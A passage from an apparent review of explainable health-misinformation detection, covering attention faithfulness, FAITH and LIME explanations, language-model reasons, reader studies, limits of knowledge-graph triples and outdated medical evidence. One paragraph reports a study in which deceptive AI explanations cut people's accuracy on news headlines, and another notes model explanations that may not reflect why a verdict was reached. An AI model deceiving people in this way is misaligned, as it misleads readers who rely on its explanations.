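On diabetes, the original weights helped a lot and the alternative ones much less, which is good evidence that the original weights identify important words. On anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original network from different random starting points, and the weights varied considerably for one class of diabetes notes. They note that this makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising. But it is also a problem for showing the weights to readers, because two equally good copies of a detector could highlight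 different words.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes avoiding the dispute by using methods designed to measure each input's importance. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considers the dispute unlikely to end soon. For DETERRENT, a more direct test would be to delete a triple such as (insulin, does not heal, diabetes) and run the program again. If the score didn't change, the triple would not be a faithful explanation. Even if attention were perfectly faithful, the triples in the case study would not refute the claim about the berry.

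### Finding the wrong statement with FAITH

FAITH scores claims by paths through a medical graph and can display the path behind each score, so its explanations are more likely to be faithful. A reader can see exactly what lowered an answer's score, apart from any claims that FAITH left out as unverifiable.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the claims FAITH scored lowest were wrong. Clinicians had rated answers to medical questions for factuality on a scale from 1 to 5. They marked the single most incorrect claim in each answer rated below 5. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.62. Recall may be lower because FAITH cannot score every claim.

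This is a respectable result, since clinicians can reasonably disagree about which of several errors is worst. But about a third of the claims FAITH picked out were not the ones the clinicians had marked. An editor could use FAITH to decide where to look first, but shouldn't delete a sentence based on its output alone.

In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. How much better this is than chance depends on how many claims each answer contains. Five claims picked at random would include the marked one 25% of the time in an answer with 20 claims, and 83% of the time in an answer with six.

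Zhou and colleagues call this test "faithfulness to medical consensus", but it measures truth, not whether the explanation reports what determined the score. A low score also doesn't supply a correction. If FAITH finds only a long path between a drug and a disease, the reader learns that the claim is doubtful but not what the drug does.

Nearly half of the errors that FAITH found in GPT-4o's output concerned the signs and symptoms of diseases. GPT-4o may well be weak on symptoms, but the graph could also cover them poorly, and the analysis relied on FAITH's own scores to identify the errors.

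### Highlighted words and sentences

A program can explain its judgment of a health news article without giving medical facts. Liu, Alsghaier and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Interpretation of a Criteria-Driven System*, built a program that judges articles on three of HealthNewsReview.org's criteria and highlights sentences as evidence. A reader can check whether a highlighted sentence mentions a price without any medical training. The program's AUC was 0.88 for discussing costs, 0.76 for explaining harms and 0.73 for identifying conflicts of interest.

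One version of the program uses LIME, a method that removes words from a text, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a simple model to the changes. The program then highlights sentences that contain the most influential words, along with keywords chosen by people, such as "insurance" and "side effect". The other version uses a separate classifier trained on sentences that people picked out as evidence.

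Liu and colleagues tested both versions on 20 articles per criterion. The table shows the share of highlighted sentences that were relevant.

| Criterion | LIME and keywords, one sentence | Sentence classifier, one sentence | LIME and keywords, six sentences | Sentence classifier, six sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 100% | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| Harms | 90% | 100% | 76% | 67% |
| Conflicts of interest | 90% | 75% | 51% | 56% |

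Many articles probably don't have six relevant sentences, which would explain much of the drop. Keywords caused other errors. The program highlighted a sentence saying that bisphosphonates, a class of bone drugs, *reduce* the risk of typical osteoporosis fractures by 24%, as though it described a harm. It also confused the prices of treatments with stock prices.

Neither version is fully faithful. In the first, keywords that people chose rank above those from LIME, even if the human-chosen ones had little effect on the verdict. In the second, one classifier judges the article and another chooses the sentences to highlight. Highlighting also works only when an article satisfies a criterion. If a story fails because it never mentions harms, there is nothing to highlight, and such omissions are among the most common faults in health news.

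Nabożny, Balcerzak and colleagues (2022), in *Improving medical experts’ efficiency of misinformation detection*, used LIME in a tool for medical experts. Nine experts labelled more than 10,000 sentences from 247 online articles, taking about 30 seconds for each. The researchers then trained classifiers to remove probably credible passages so experts could spend their time on the rest. On average, this made non-credible passages 2.2 times as common among the passages left to check.

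The researchers calculated this gain from existing labels and did not time experts using the tool. For heart supplements, filtering raised the share of non-credible passages from 44.7% to 64.9%, but 13.6% of the passages it removed were non-credible. By these figures, experts would never see about 12% of the non-credible passages on this topic.

LIME's explanations show why experts should be careful with these filters. One classifier accepted a passage about the side effects of antibiotics largely because it contained the word "antibiotics", complex sentences and cautious expressions such as "did not determine". Another rejected a passage about diets for autism because of words like "product", "approach" and "dramatic". Both verdicts were correct, but neither explanation gives a medical reason. If LIME approximates the classifier well, the explanations are still useful, because an expert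 can see from them that the classifier was reacting to wording. Nabożny and colleagues did not test whether experts use them this way.

### Written reasons

Language models can explain a verdict in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to follow than a list of words or triples. But the explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is correct. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested this on 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real study. Science Feedback's reviewers had explained what was wrong with each claim.

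Ghafoor and colleagues gave three models the claims and the full studies. They split each explanation into lines of reasoning, each made up of the relevant findings, the mismatch with the claim, and the type of error, such as a hasty generalisation. A line counted as matching the experts' reasoning if it named the same type of error and its parts had a similar meaning.

| Model | Claims correctly rejected, with the study | Claims correctly rejected, without the study | Claims with reasoning that matched the experts' |
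|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 84.9% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 82.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 76.6% | 8.3% |

Different reasoning isn't necessarily wrong, since a bad claim can have several faults. Ghafoor and colleagues therefore also accepted lines of reasoning that the study supported and that were relevant and sufficient to reject the claim. With these included, between 80% and 87% of each model's lines passed. The remaining 13% to 20% would be a problem for an editor, because they accompany correct verdicts and may sound just as convincing. (The checks were not fully independent. The three models also served as judges, and one of the researchers checked the explanations against the studies while knowing which model had written them.)

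Surprisingly, all three models rejected more of the claims without the study than with it. They may have memorized published fact-checks, or the study may have made the claims look better supported. Because every claim in the test was false, a model could also score well by tending to reject claims. In any of these cases, a model could reach a verdict for one reason and then give a different, valid reason from the study. Ghafoor and colleagues' method would accept that explanation because it tests whether the reasoning is sound, not whether the reasoning led to the verdict.

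### Effects on readers

A convincing explanation is harmful if it persuades people to accept a wrong verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people recruited online. Each person saw eight claims on general topics, each with a language model's verdict, its degree of certainty and two documents they could open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also received reasons for the verdict, another reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third no explanation. For each claim, people chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

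| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. In every group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so explanations didn't make them noticeably better at telling the two apart. People still rated the reasons for the verdict as more useful than no explanation. They also opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, which is worrying if the explanation is wrong.

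Other experiments found that people accept many wrong AI verdicts. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. When the two differed, they switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Deliberate deception can do more damage. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations lowered people's accuracy on news headlines by 14 percentage points compared with no feedback.

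Showing readers the evidence itself seems safer than explaining it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which convincing but wrong explanations left readers worse off than no explanation did, while retrieved passages were safer. But the evidence has to be easy to reach. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the documents were on the same screen, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links.

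People may still misjudge the evidence they read. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. This would be a poor guide to health news, because dubious claims can also include statistics, such as "10,000x more effective". A checker should therefore name the source of each passage and describe the type of study.

None of these experiments tested triples from a medical graph. Warren and colleagues cite one in which people judged the credibility of news and social media posts more accurately with written explanations than with graphical ones. A graph-based checker might therefore work better if it showed a triple as a sentence, next to the passage it came from, instead of drawing the graph. Readers could then notice that a sentence about insulin doesn't mention chaste tree berry.

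## Medical claims that do not fit into triples

A health story can mislead readers without containing a false statement. Gary Schwitzer of HealthNewsReview.org told Poynter that a journalist can be "100 percent factually correct and still be almost useless" to readers. *Fact-checking faces steep challenges in health care* (Schwitzer, 2019) gives an example from Healthline, a website that says a panel of experts checks its stories. Healthline's story about a new multiple sclerosis drug left out the side effects and used a quotation from the drug company's news release.

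A graph of plain triples doesn't help much with such stories, because a triple contains about as much information as a headline.

### What a triple leaves out

Take a made-up headline, "New pill halves the risk of stroke". Suppose it reports a trial of 20,000 people aged 40 to 55 with slightly raised blood pressure. Half took 20 milligrams of the drug every day for two years and half took a placebo. Twenty people had a stroke on the placebo and ten on the drug:

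relative reduction = (20 − 10) / 20 = 50%

absolute reduction = 20/10,000 − 10/10,000 = 1 in 1,000

people who must take the drug to prevent one stroke = 1 / 0.001 = 1,000

The headline is accurate, and it fits the triple (new pill, reduces risk for, stroke). "Reduces risk for" is one of the relations that Papanikou and colleagues list for KnowLife, so a checker could look the claim up and accept it. But the triple would be the same for drugs with very different benefits:

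| Strokes without the drug | Strokes with the drug | Relative reduction | People treated to prevent one stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 50% | 100 |
| 200 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 | 50% | 10 |

The triple loses most other details of the trial too, so a misleading story could get them wrong without contradicting it.

| Detail | In the trial | What a misleading story could say |
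|---|---|---|
| Dose | 20 milligrams a day | One pill a week is enough |
| Population | Ages 40 to 55, slightly raised blood pressure | Everyone should take it |
| Comparison | Placebo | It beats existing drugs |
| Side effects | Serious bleeding in 30 people on the drug and 10 on the placebo | It has no drawbacks |
| Study type | Randomised trial in people | Nothing at all, and readers can't tell it from a study in mice |
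| Certainty | Only 30 strokes in total | The benefit is proven |

The graph could store the bleeding as a second triple, (new pill, creates risk for, bleeding). But the two triples wouldn't show that the pill caused two extra cases of serious bleeding for every stroke it prevented. They also wouldn't show how uncertain the benefit is. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 77% lower risk of stroke to a 7% higher one, so the pill may not lower the risk at all.

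A better choice of relations can avoid some losses. Schwitzer criticises stories about a study that found a statistical association between soft drinks and early death. Reuters reported that soft drinks "may raise the risk", and CNN suggested giving them up. A graph with separate relations for "is associated with" and "causes" could distinguish the study's finding from a causal claim. KnowLife has "causes" and "creates risk for", but Papanikou and colleagues don't list a plain association among its relations.

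### Which of the ten criteria a graph could help with

HealthNewsReview.org's ten criteria suggest how much of a reviewer's work a knowledge graph could do. The table groups the criteria by what a program would need to apply them.

| Criterion | What a program would need |
|---|---|
| **A stored fact could help** | |
| Existing alternatives | Other treatments for the same disease |
| Novelty | Similar treatments and when they came out |
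| Availability | Whether regulators have approved the treatment |
| Disease-mongering | A list of recognised diseases (of limited use, since medical vocabularies also include baldness) |
| **Needs numbers or evidence grades** | |
| Benefits | Absolute risks with and without the treatment |
| Harms | Side effects and how often they occur |
| Quality of evidence | Study type, size and certainty |
| **Concerns only what the article contains or omits** | |
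| Costs | Any reasonable discussion of costs |
| Sources and conflicts of interest | Who is quoted, and who pays them |
| Reliance on a news release | The release, to compare with the article |

The sorting is rough, since most of the criteria partly concern omissions. Costs are in the last group because reviewers didn't require an exact price. According to *Implementing the ’10 criteria’ in your medical research reporting* (2019), a guide from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reviewers typically rewarded a reasonable attempt to discuss long-term costs, even when the figures were hard to determine. Text classifiers already do comparatively well on this criterion.

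Schwitzer counted 7,784 unsatisfactory marks from the reviewers. About 45% were for the three criteria that need numbers or grades, 29% for the four that a stored fact could help with, and 26% for the rest. Schwitzer considers the five criteria that gave journalists the most trouble to be the most important. By his counts, these are costs, benefits, harms, quality of evidence and alternatives, and plain triples would help mainly with the last.

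A graph could be more useful if the program looked up the drug's known side effects and checked whether the article mentions them, instead of looking up the article's claims. KnowLife would suit this well, because most of its facts are side effects and drug interactions. The program could then show an editor which side effects are missing, though the editor would still have to find out how common they are. This wouldn't work for a drug so new that no graph lists its side effects.

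### Adding conditions to a link

The most direct remedy is to give a fact more than three parts. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a common first choice for high blood pressure. People with narrowed arteries to both kidneys should not take it, and amlodipine is the better choice for them. Triples can record that both drugs treat high blood pressure, and even that lisinopril is unsuitable for these patients, but they don't record that doctors otherwise prefer lisinopril or when that preference changes.

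Parekh and colleagues give each link in the graph a list of conditions, such as "during pregnancy" or "with renal impairment". Given a question, a language model marks every condition as met, violated or unknown. The program then searches for an answer along links whose conditions are compatible with the question.

Parekh and colleagues tested this on 100 questions whose answers depend on a condition. For suspected appendicitis, for example, the preferred scan is CT in adults but ultrasound in children. They report that their system chose the right answer for the condition more reliably than existing methods. Some of the questions may not be clear-cut, though, since three reviewers with medical expertise agreed on the answer's accuracy for only 20 of the 30 they checked.

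These questions all state the relevant condition, which headlines rarely do. For the headline "New pill halves the risk of stroke", the model would have to mark nearly every condition as unknown. A checker could still list those conditions as details the story should have included.

The extra parts also make extraction harder. Suppose a program gets each part of a fact right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get 73% of triples completely right, but only 43% of facts with eight parts (the original three plus dose, population, comparison, size of effect and study type). Facts with more parts are also less likely to match each other. Two trials of the same drug at different doses would no longer support the same link, so a filter that keeps only repeated facts would discard more true ones.

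*Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) avoids part of this problem by keeping the ordinary links and attaching the conditions as notes. Programs that follow paths can still use the graph, but they lose the conditions if they ignore the notes.

### Population, intervention, comparison and outcome

Doctors often break a medical question into four parts, known as PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For the stroke trial, these would be adults aged 40 to 55 with slightly raised blood pressure, the new pill, a placebo, and strokes within two years. A program could fill in one PICO record from the article and another from the study, then compare them part by part. If the article's population was "people" and the study's was "mice", the comparison would show the mismatch.

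*Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this is much harder with claims from ordinary people. Five clinical experts judged claims from Reddit health forums. For each claim, a program retrieved ten abstracts of randomised trials using its population, intervention and outcome. The researchers left out the comparison because people rarely state one, as in "Vitamin C cured my flu".

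In the final round, each expert judged the same five claims. They chose "No Relevant Abstracts" in 20 of the 25 judgements, even though the researchers had tried to filter out claims that trials could not test. One claim was that grapefruit might change how two epilepsy drugs work. No randomised trial had tested this, and such a trial may not be feasible.

The experts also disagreed about what was relevant. The table shows their agreement as κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

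| What the experts judged | κ |
|---|---|
| Whether the abstract's intervention was relevant | 0.714 |
| Whether its population was relevant | 0.416 |
| Whether its outcome was relevant | 0.200 |
| Whether the evidence as a whole supported the claim | 0.124 |

Outcomes were difficult partly because the claims were vague. One post suggested that pineapple juice was good for sinus issues, but didn't say how quickly it should work. The lowest κ understates the agreement, because κ tends to be low when one answer dominates, and all five experts agreed that three of the claims had no relevant abstracts. The exact figures also don't mean much with so few claims.

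PICO records should work better for news because a health story usually reports a particular study, which the program can use instead of searching for one that matches.

Deka and Singh tested a simpler version, in which they prompted language models to use the PICO framework when judging a claim. Without retrieved abstracts, this lowered macro F1 for nine of 11 models (average change −0.018). With abstracts, it raised macro F1 for ten of 11 (average change +0.018), and most of that gain came from the four smallest models. Perhaps the framework helps weaker models detect that an abstract concerns different patients from those in the claim, which stronger models can do without it.

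### Keeping the source with the statement

A nanopublication stores a single statement together with, but separate from, information about where it came from, such as the scientific method behind it (*Rosetta Statements*, 2024). Each one has its own identifier, so people can cite it like a paper. A checker that used (ginger extract, inhibits, tumour growth) from a nanopublication could show that the statement came from an experiment in mice.

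Recording the source of a triple takes relatively little extra work, because the program that extracts the triple already has the paper. But a source doesn't make a statement true, and a nanopublication extracted from a fraudulent paper would still have an accurate record of its source. The standard format also describes one source per statement, so it needs an extension for conclusions that combine many studies.

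*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tests a graph for rare diseases whose links carry PubMed sources and a rating of their quality. The researchers planted 15 errors to test a language model that uses the graph. The model resisted 80% of them, apparently because of what it had learned in training, and repeated two. All 15 could be traced to the source cited for them, so a person could have found the mistakes. The paper estimates that this reduces checking time by roughly 50% to 64%. That would help an editor, but rare diseases are not a usual subject of health news.

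### Links with evidence grades

Readers who know the source of a claim still have to judge how good the evidence is. GRADE, a widely used system, rates the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high, and experts lower the grade for problems such as conflicting results or too few patients. They would probably lower the stroke trial's evidence by at least one level because the trial recorded only 30 strokes. If the graph stored that grade with the link, a checker could flag a story that called the benefit proven.

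A grade describes how strong the evidence for a claim is, not whether the claim is true. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) includes 395 once-standard medical practices that later trials overturned. Many had seemed strongly supported.

The main obstacle is that experts have graded few claims. Tayebi Arasteh collected 20,611 graded claims, but only 346 came from the collection's two expert panels, which advise on preventive care and public health in the United States. Another 19,870 came from an automatic database of trials and got their grades from a program's estimate of each trial's risk of bias.

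Combining grades from different systems can also lose information. One of the panels gives a D to services it recommends against because it is at least moderately certain that they have no net benefit. Tayebi Arasteh converted D to "very low", the same level as insufficient evidence, so a checker using the converted grades couldn't distinguish a service that probably has no net benefit from one with too little evidence to judge.

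Language models may be able to grade the rest, but open models did poorly in one test. Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 of them to grade claims, and the median model with usable answers was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test was partly unfair because most of the grades depended on how a trial ranked against others in the database, and the models saw only a sentence about the trial's findings. A current model with access to the full paper could do much better.

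Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal numbers, which reached a median accuracy of 47%. He concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that does not appear in their answers. But answering "low" every time would have scored 49%. The classifier ranked claims better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.718, but one that used only word counts reached 0.789. The wording of a claim therefore partly predicts its grade, and the models' internal numbers added nothing to that prediction.

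These results are a reason to be careful with systems that let a language model rate evidence by itself. *A phenotype-driven and evidence-governed framework for knowledge graph enrichment and hypotheses discovery* (2026) describes a graph that ranks claims by study type, by how well the study's population matches the people in question, and by a language model's confidence. A person can check the study type and population more easily than the model's confidence.

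### A graph with probabilities

Garrido-Merchán, Puente and Palacios (2020), in *Fake News Detection by means of Uncertainty Weighted Causal Graphs*, store how often a cause leads to its effect. Their program takes this from adverbs in trusted texts, so "smoking usually causes lung cancer" and "smoking seldom causes lung cancer" give different probability distributions. It then compares the stored distribution with that of a new claim:

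fake score = (0.8 × D + 0.2 × H)³

D = 1 − e^(−KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two distributions become more different. H is the uncertainty of the stored link, on a scale from 0 to 1. If KL is 3 and H is 0.6, D is 0.95 and the fake score is 0.88³, or about 68%. (The paper's formula has no plus sign. Without one, no score could exceed 0.4%, so this is probably a misprint.)

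The program did what it should on artificial data. After learning links with "usually" and "normally", it gave claims with "infrequently" and "seldom" fake scores of 78% to 80%. The only test on real health claims used a graph of lung cancer facts from the Mayo Clinic and two tweets, from which the researchers took five claims:

| Tweet | Claim taken from it | Fake score |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes nearly nine in ten lung cancer deaths, and radon, pollution and other things play a smaller role | Smoking constantly causes lung cancer | 49% |
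| Same tweet | Radon gas hardly ever causes lung cancer | 66% |
| Same tweet | Secondhand smoke hardly ever causes lung cancer | 56% |
| Cigarettes equal lung cancer and death | Smoking always causes lung cancer | 71% |
| Same tweet | Lung cancer always causes death | 69% |

Garrido-Merchán and colleagues present this as a success because the system rejected the tweets as a source. But the first tweet is broadly correct, and its three claims have an average fake score of 57%. The problem began when its statistics were converted into adverbs. Smoking causes nine in ten lung cancer deaths, but this doesn't mean that nine in ten smokers get lung cancer, and most never do. Similarly, "hardly ever" understates "a smaller role" than smoking.

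The researchers expected their method to beat the transformer BERT but did not compare them, and two tweets would have been far too few for a comparison.

Probabilities could be more useful if they came from the studies. A link for the stroke pill could store the estimated 50% reduction and its confidence interval. The program could then accept "halved the risk in one trial" and flag "proven to halve the risk". But somebody would have to extract these numbers correctly, for the right population and period.

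### When plain triples are enough

Rejecting the claim that ginger cures cancer requires none of these additions, because the dose and the study population hardly matter if the remedy doesn't cure anyone. The relations "heals" and "does not heal" cover most claims about miracle cures, provided somebody has entered the negative fact.

Such claims can also reach many people. Schwitzer describes a Facebook page with more than 780,000 followers that sent people to a website about "The Big Diabetes Lie". The site sold a $55 book and told people with diabetes that their drugs and insulin injections would fail. A simple tool that caught only claims like these could prevent more harm than a sophisticated tool that corrected relative risks.

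Direct estimates of how much health misinformation is this blunt are hard to find, and the amount probably depends on the source. In mainstream news, the largest share of HealthNewsReview.org's unsatisfactory marks concerned numbers and evidence, which plain triples handle badly. Many of the forum claims that Joseph and colleagues studied were too vague or too unusual for trials to settle. Pages that sell cures probably contain more plain falsehoods, but counting pages would understate the importance of the few that reach hundreds of thousands of people.

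A fact-checking program can find support for even a blunt falsehood if the graph's relations are too crude. A program checking the website's claim that insulin injections fail could treat DETERRENT's triple (insulin, does not heal, diabetes) as support. For the program to reject the claim, the graph would need another relation, as in (insulin, controls, diabetes).

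## When the medical evidence changes

A triple that is correct when added to a knowledge graph can be wrong a few months later. Medical knowledge changes in at least four ways, and each requires a different correction to the graph.

| Change | Example | Correction to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence settles an open question | In 2011, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019, they concluded that the drugs may help. | Add a triple |
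| A better study reverses a finding | Early reports in 2020 suggested that hydroxychloroquine clears the coronavirus faster. A randomised trial in May 2020 found no difference. | Mark the old triple as superseded and add the new result |
| A journal retracts a paper | In May 2026, a journal retracted a 2010 study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine to autism. | Remove the paper's support from every triple that relied on it |
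| An official body changes its advice | In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. | Record the new position and the date |

The antibiotics example comes from *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), which tested how up to date language models' medical knowledge is. Both reviews are by Cochrane, which specialises in systematic reviews. A graph with no triple on the question was correct in 2011 and only needed one added in 2019. The other three changes are harder because somebody has to find and correct existing triples.

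### Hydroxychloroquine at four dates

On 28 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised doctors to give hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two closely related malaria drugs, to some hospital patients with COVID-19. It withdrew the authorisation on 15 June and explained both decisions in a memorandum (FDA, 2020).

The evidence in March was thin. Laboratory studies had found that the drugs act against the virus. A brief report on 100 patients in China described faster recovery, and French researchers reported that the amount of virus fell faster in 20 patients on hydroxychloroquine than in a non-randomised comparison group. The law required only that it be reasonable to believe the drugs "may be effective" and that their benefits outweighed their risks. The triple (hydroxychloroquine, treats, COVID-19) would therefore have overstated the FDA's position even on the day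 of the authorisation.

By June, a randomised trial with 150 hospital patients had found that those on hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no faster. A much larger randomised trial had found no reduction in deaths, time in hospital or the need for a ventilator. The FDA's pharmacologists had also re-examined the laboratory studies. The original argument relied on the drugs' high concentration in the lungs, but the pharmacologists argued that only the free drug counts, and that the authorised doses would provide far too little of it to stop the virus. A program that checks only for new trials would miss this kind of correction.

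The table shows how a checker could judge the headline "Hydroxychloroquine treats COVID-19" with graphs from four dates.

| Date of the graph | Relevant content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | No node for COVID-19 | Unknown under the open-world assumption, false under the closed-world assumption |
| 28 March 2020 | (hydroxychloroquine, treats, COVID-19), from the early reports | Supported |
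| 14 May 2020 | The same triple, and a trial in which the drug did not clear the virus faster | Conflicting evidence |
| 15 June 2020 | (hydroxychloroquine, is unlikely to treat, COVID-19) | Contradicted |

The closed-world checker would have given the right answer in January, but only because it rejects every claim, true or false, about a disease that isn't in the graph.

### The claim's date and the fact's date

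The date of the headline matters as well. "Hydroxychloroquine is authorised for COVID-19" was true on 1 April 2020 and false on 1 July. A checker can handle this if the triple has a start and an end:

(FDA, authorises for COVID-19, hydroxychloroquine, from 28 March 2020, to 15 June 2020)

A claim about time t matches the triple if from ≤ t < to. A plain triple can't store the two dates, so graph builders either make the fact a node linked to the dates or attach the dates as an extra statement about the triple. The relation also has to be specific. Hydroxychloroquine kept its ordinary approval for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis throughout, so a headline saying the FDA had "banned" the drug would have been false in July.

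Start and end dates suit authorisations and recommendations, which begin and end on a particular day. For medical effects, the graph should instead store the date of each piece of evidence, because the evidence can change when the effect has not. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, probably didn't work against COVID-19 before 15 June either. With dated evidence, a checker could give two verdicts on an article from April 2020 that reported the French results as promising: the article was a fair account of the evidence at the time, and its conclusion is now known to be wrong.

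A reader with COVID-19 who finds the article today needs a verdict based on current evidence, but someone grading the journalist or labelling articles to train a detector needs one based on the evidence available when the article was published. If the training labels were based on current evidence, the detector could learn to treat careful reporting of early results as a sign of fake news.

It also helps to store a third date, the day the graph acquired the fact. If an editor asks why the checker accepted a claim in July, evidence from June explains the decision only if the graph already contained that evidence in July. This date also lets researchers restore the graph to an earlier state, which they need for a fair test on old articles.

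### How existing knowledge bases age

Few health news detectors use any of these dates. Cui and colleagues list as a limitation that DETERRENT does not use an article's publication date. Its articles span 2014 to 2019, but all are linked to the same copy of KnowLife. If the evidence on a drug changed in 2016, articles from before and after the change would be linked to the same facts.

Dar and colleagues describe CogiGraph's graph as static and warn that updating large graphs can take a lot of computing power. Adding triples from true training items, as they do, makes outdated information more of a problem, because news can be true when it appears and out of date soon after. If one of those items had accurately reported the authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, the graph would still have contained that claim after the authorisation ended in June 2020.

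A large graph can be as outdated as a small one. SemMedDB held 98 million triples in June 2019, but none of them covered COVID-19, and neither did HealthNewsReview.org's reviews. KnowLife held 542,689 facts in 2015, and the version that Cui and colleagues used in 2020 had 591,171 triples. If the two counts are comparable, the graph grew by only 9% in about five years, while PubMed gained several million papers.

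The US National Library of Medicine releases a new edition of UMLS, the large medical vocabulary, twice a year. Once editors have prepared a new concept, it waits about three months on average for the next edition. That is fast enough for most of medicine, but the whole hydroxychloroquine authorisation could have fitted between two editions. Users also have to install each new edition. In 2020, SemRep still used the 2006 edition by default, so it had no concept for COVID-19.

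CimpleKG should stay current much better because it adds fact-checks daily, although somebody still has to check each claim first. *TrumorGPT* describes keeping graphs up to date as an ongoing challenge, and its system relies on regular updates that include recent verified health news. These updates help the system react faster to a new disease, but in April 2020 the latest verified news would have included the authorisation of hydroxychloroquine.

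### Outdated answers from language models

A language model's training text also ends at some date. To measure the effect, Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini turn each into a question and a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 question-verdict pairs. A physician and a biomedical engineer checked 100 of them and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

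Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them (33%). These 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA. The two annotators checked every verdict in it by hand.

| Verdict | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

The most common change was from too little evidence to a definite answer. A knowledge graph can handle this by adding a triple, since a question with too little evidence should not have one yet. But some verdicts changed from supported or refuted to not enough information, and a graph that only gains triples would get those wrong.

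Vladika and colleagues asked eight language models for their verdicts without giving them any documents. On the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, the models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. Guessing at random among the three verdicts would give the outdated one 33% of the time, and always answering "not enough information" would do so 46% of the time. The models' macro F1 was between 26% and 35% for the latest verdicts and between 27% and 36% for the outdated ones, while guessing would score about 33% on either. The models did badly on these questions, but their scores are weak evidence that they remembered the old verdicts.

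Other results from the paper support that explanation better. Averaged over five of the models, F1 on the full dataset was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before, though recent questions could also be harder. The public training text of one model, OLMo 2, mentions older reviews more often than newer ones. Most of the latest verdicts date from before 2023, when the models' training text ended, so the models could have learned them, but the old conclusions probably appeared in that text many more times. *MedREQAL* (2024), a paper on an earlier dataset of the same kind, also found that models tend to cite rather old studies.

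In a further test, five of the models received the abstract of the first paper that PubMed returned for each question.

| Model | Macro F1 without the abstract | Macro F1 with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.0% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 39.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.7% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.1% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.2% | 35.4% |

A single abstract improved every model's scores, and the smallest model improved so much that it overtook the rest. The scores were still low, perhaps because the first result was often the wrong paper or an old one. All of these models came out between 2023 and January 2025. Newer models have more recent training text, and many can run their own searches, but their training text also ends at a certain date.

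### What it takes to make an update

No study seems to have measured how long the same medical updates take in a search index, a graph and a language model, but the steps involved give a rough idea.

| System | To add a new paper | To remove a retracted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Store the text and update the word counts | Delete the text |
| Graph for looking up claims | Extract the triples, link them to nodes and check for conflicts | Find the triples that came from the paper and see what else supports them |
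| Detector trained on a graph | The same, then recompute the numbers for the nodes and probably retrain | The same |
| Text classifier | Label new articles and retrain | Find the labels that relied on the paper, correct them and retrain |
| Language model | Train it further or edit the stored knowledge | Try to make it unlearn the paper |

The search index clearly takes the least work to update. With a method like BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a claim, adding an abstract changes the total number of texts and the counts for the few hundred words it contains. The language model takes the most work to update, and the results are the least predictable. Vladika and colleagues describe model editing and unlearning as promising directions, not as finished tools.

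Updating a search index is easy, but it can leave work for later. When the 2019 review on antibiotics is added, the 2011 review is still there, and a search may return either. The language model then has to choose between them every time somebody asks. With a graph, a person or program can settle the conflict once, when adding the new fact.

Vladika and colleagues suggest ranking search results by date and by the quality of the source. A simple way to favour recent papers would be to multiply each paper's search score by

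2^(−age / h)

where h is the number of years after which a paper's weight halves. With h set to 5, a search in 2020 would multiply the score of the 2011 review by 0.29 and that of the 2019 review by 0.87. On its own, though, this rule would have favoured the newest reports on hydroxychloroquine over everything else, including the weakest of them. Quality has to count as well.

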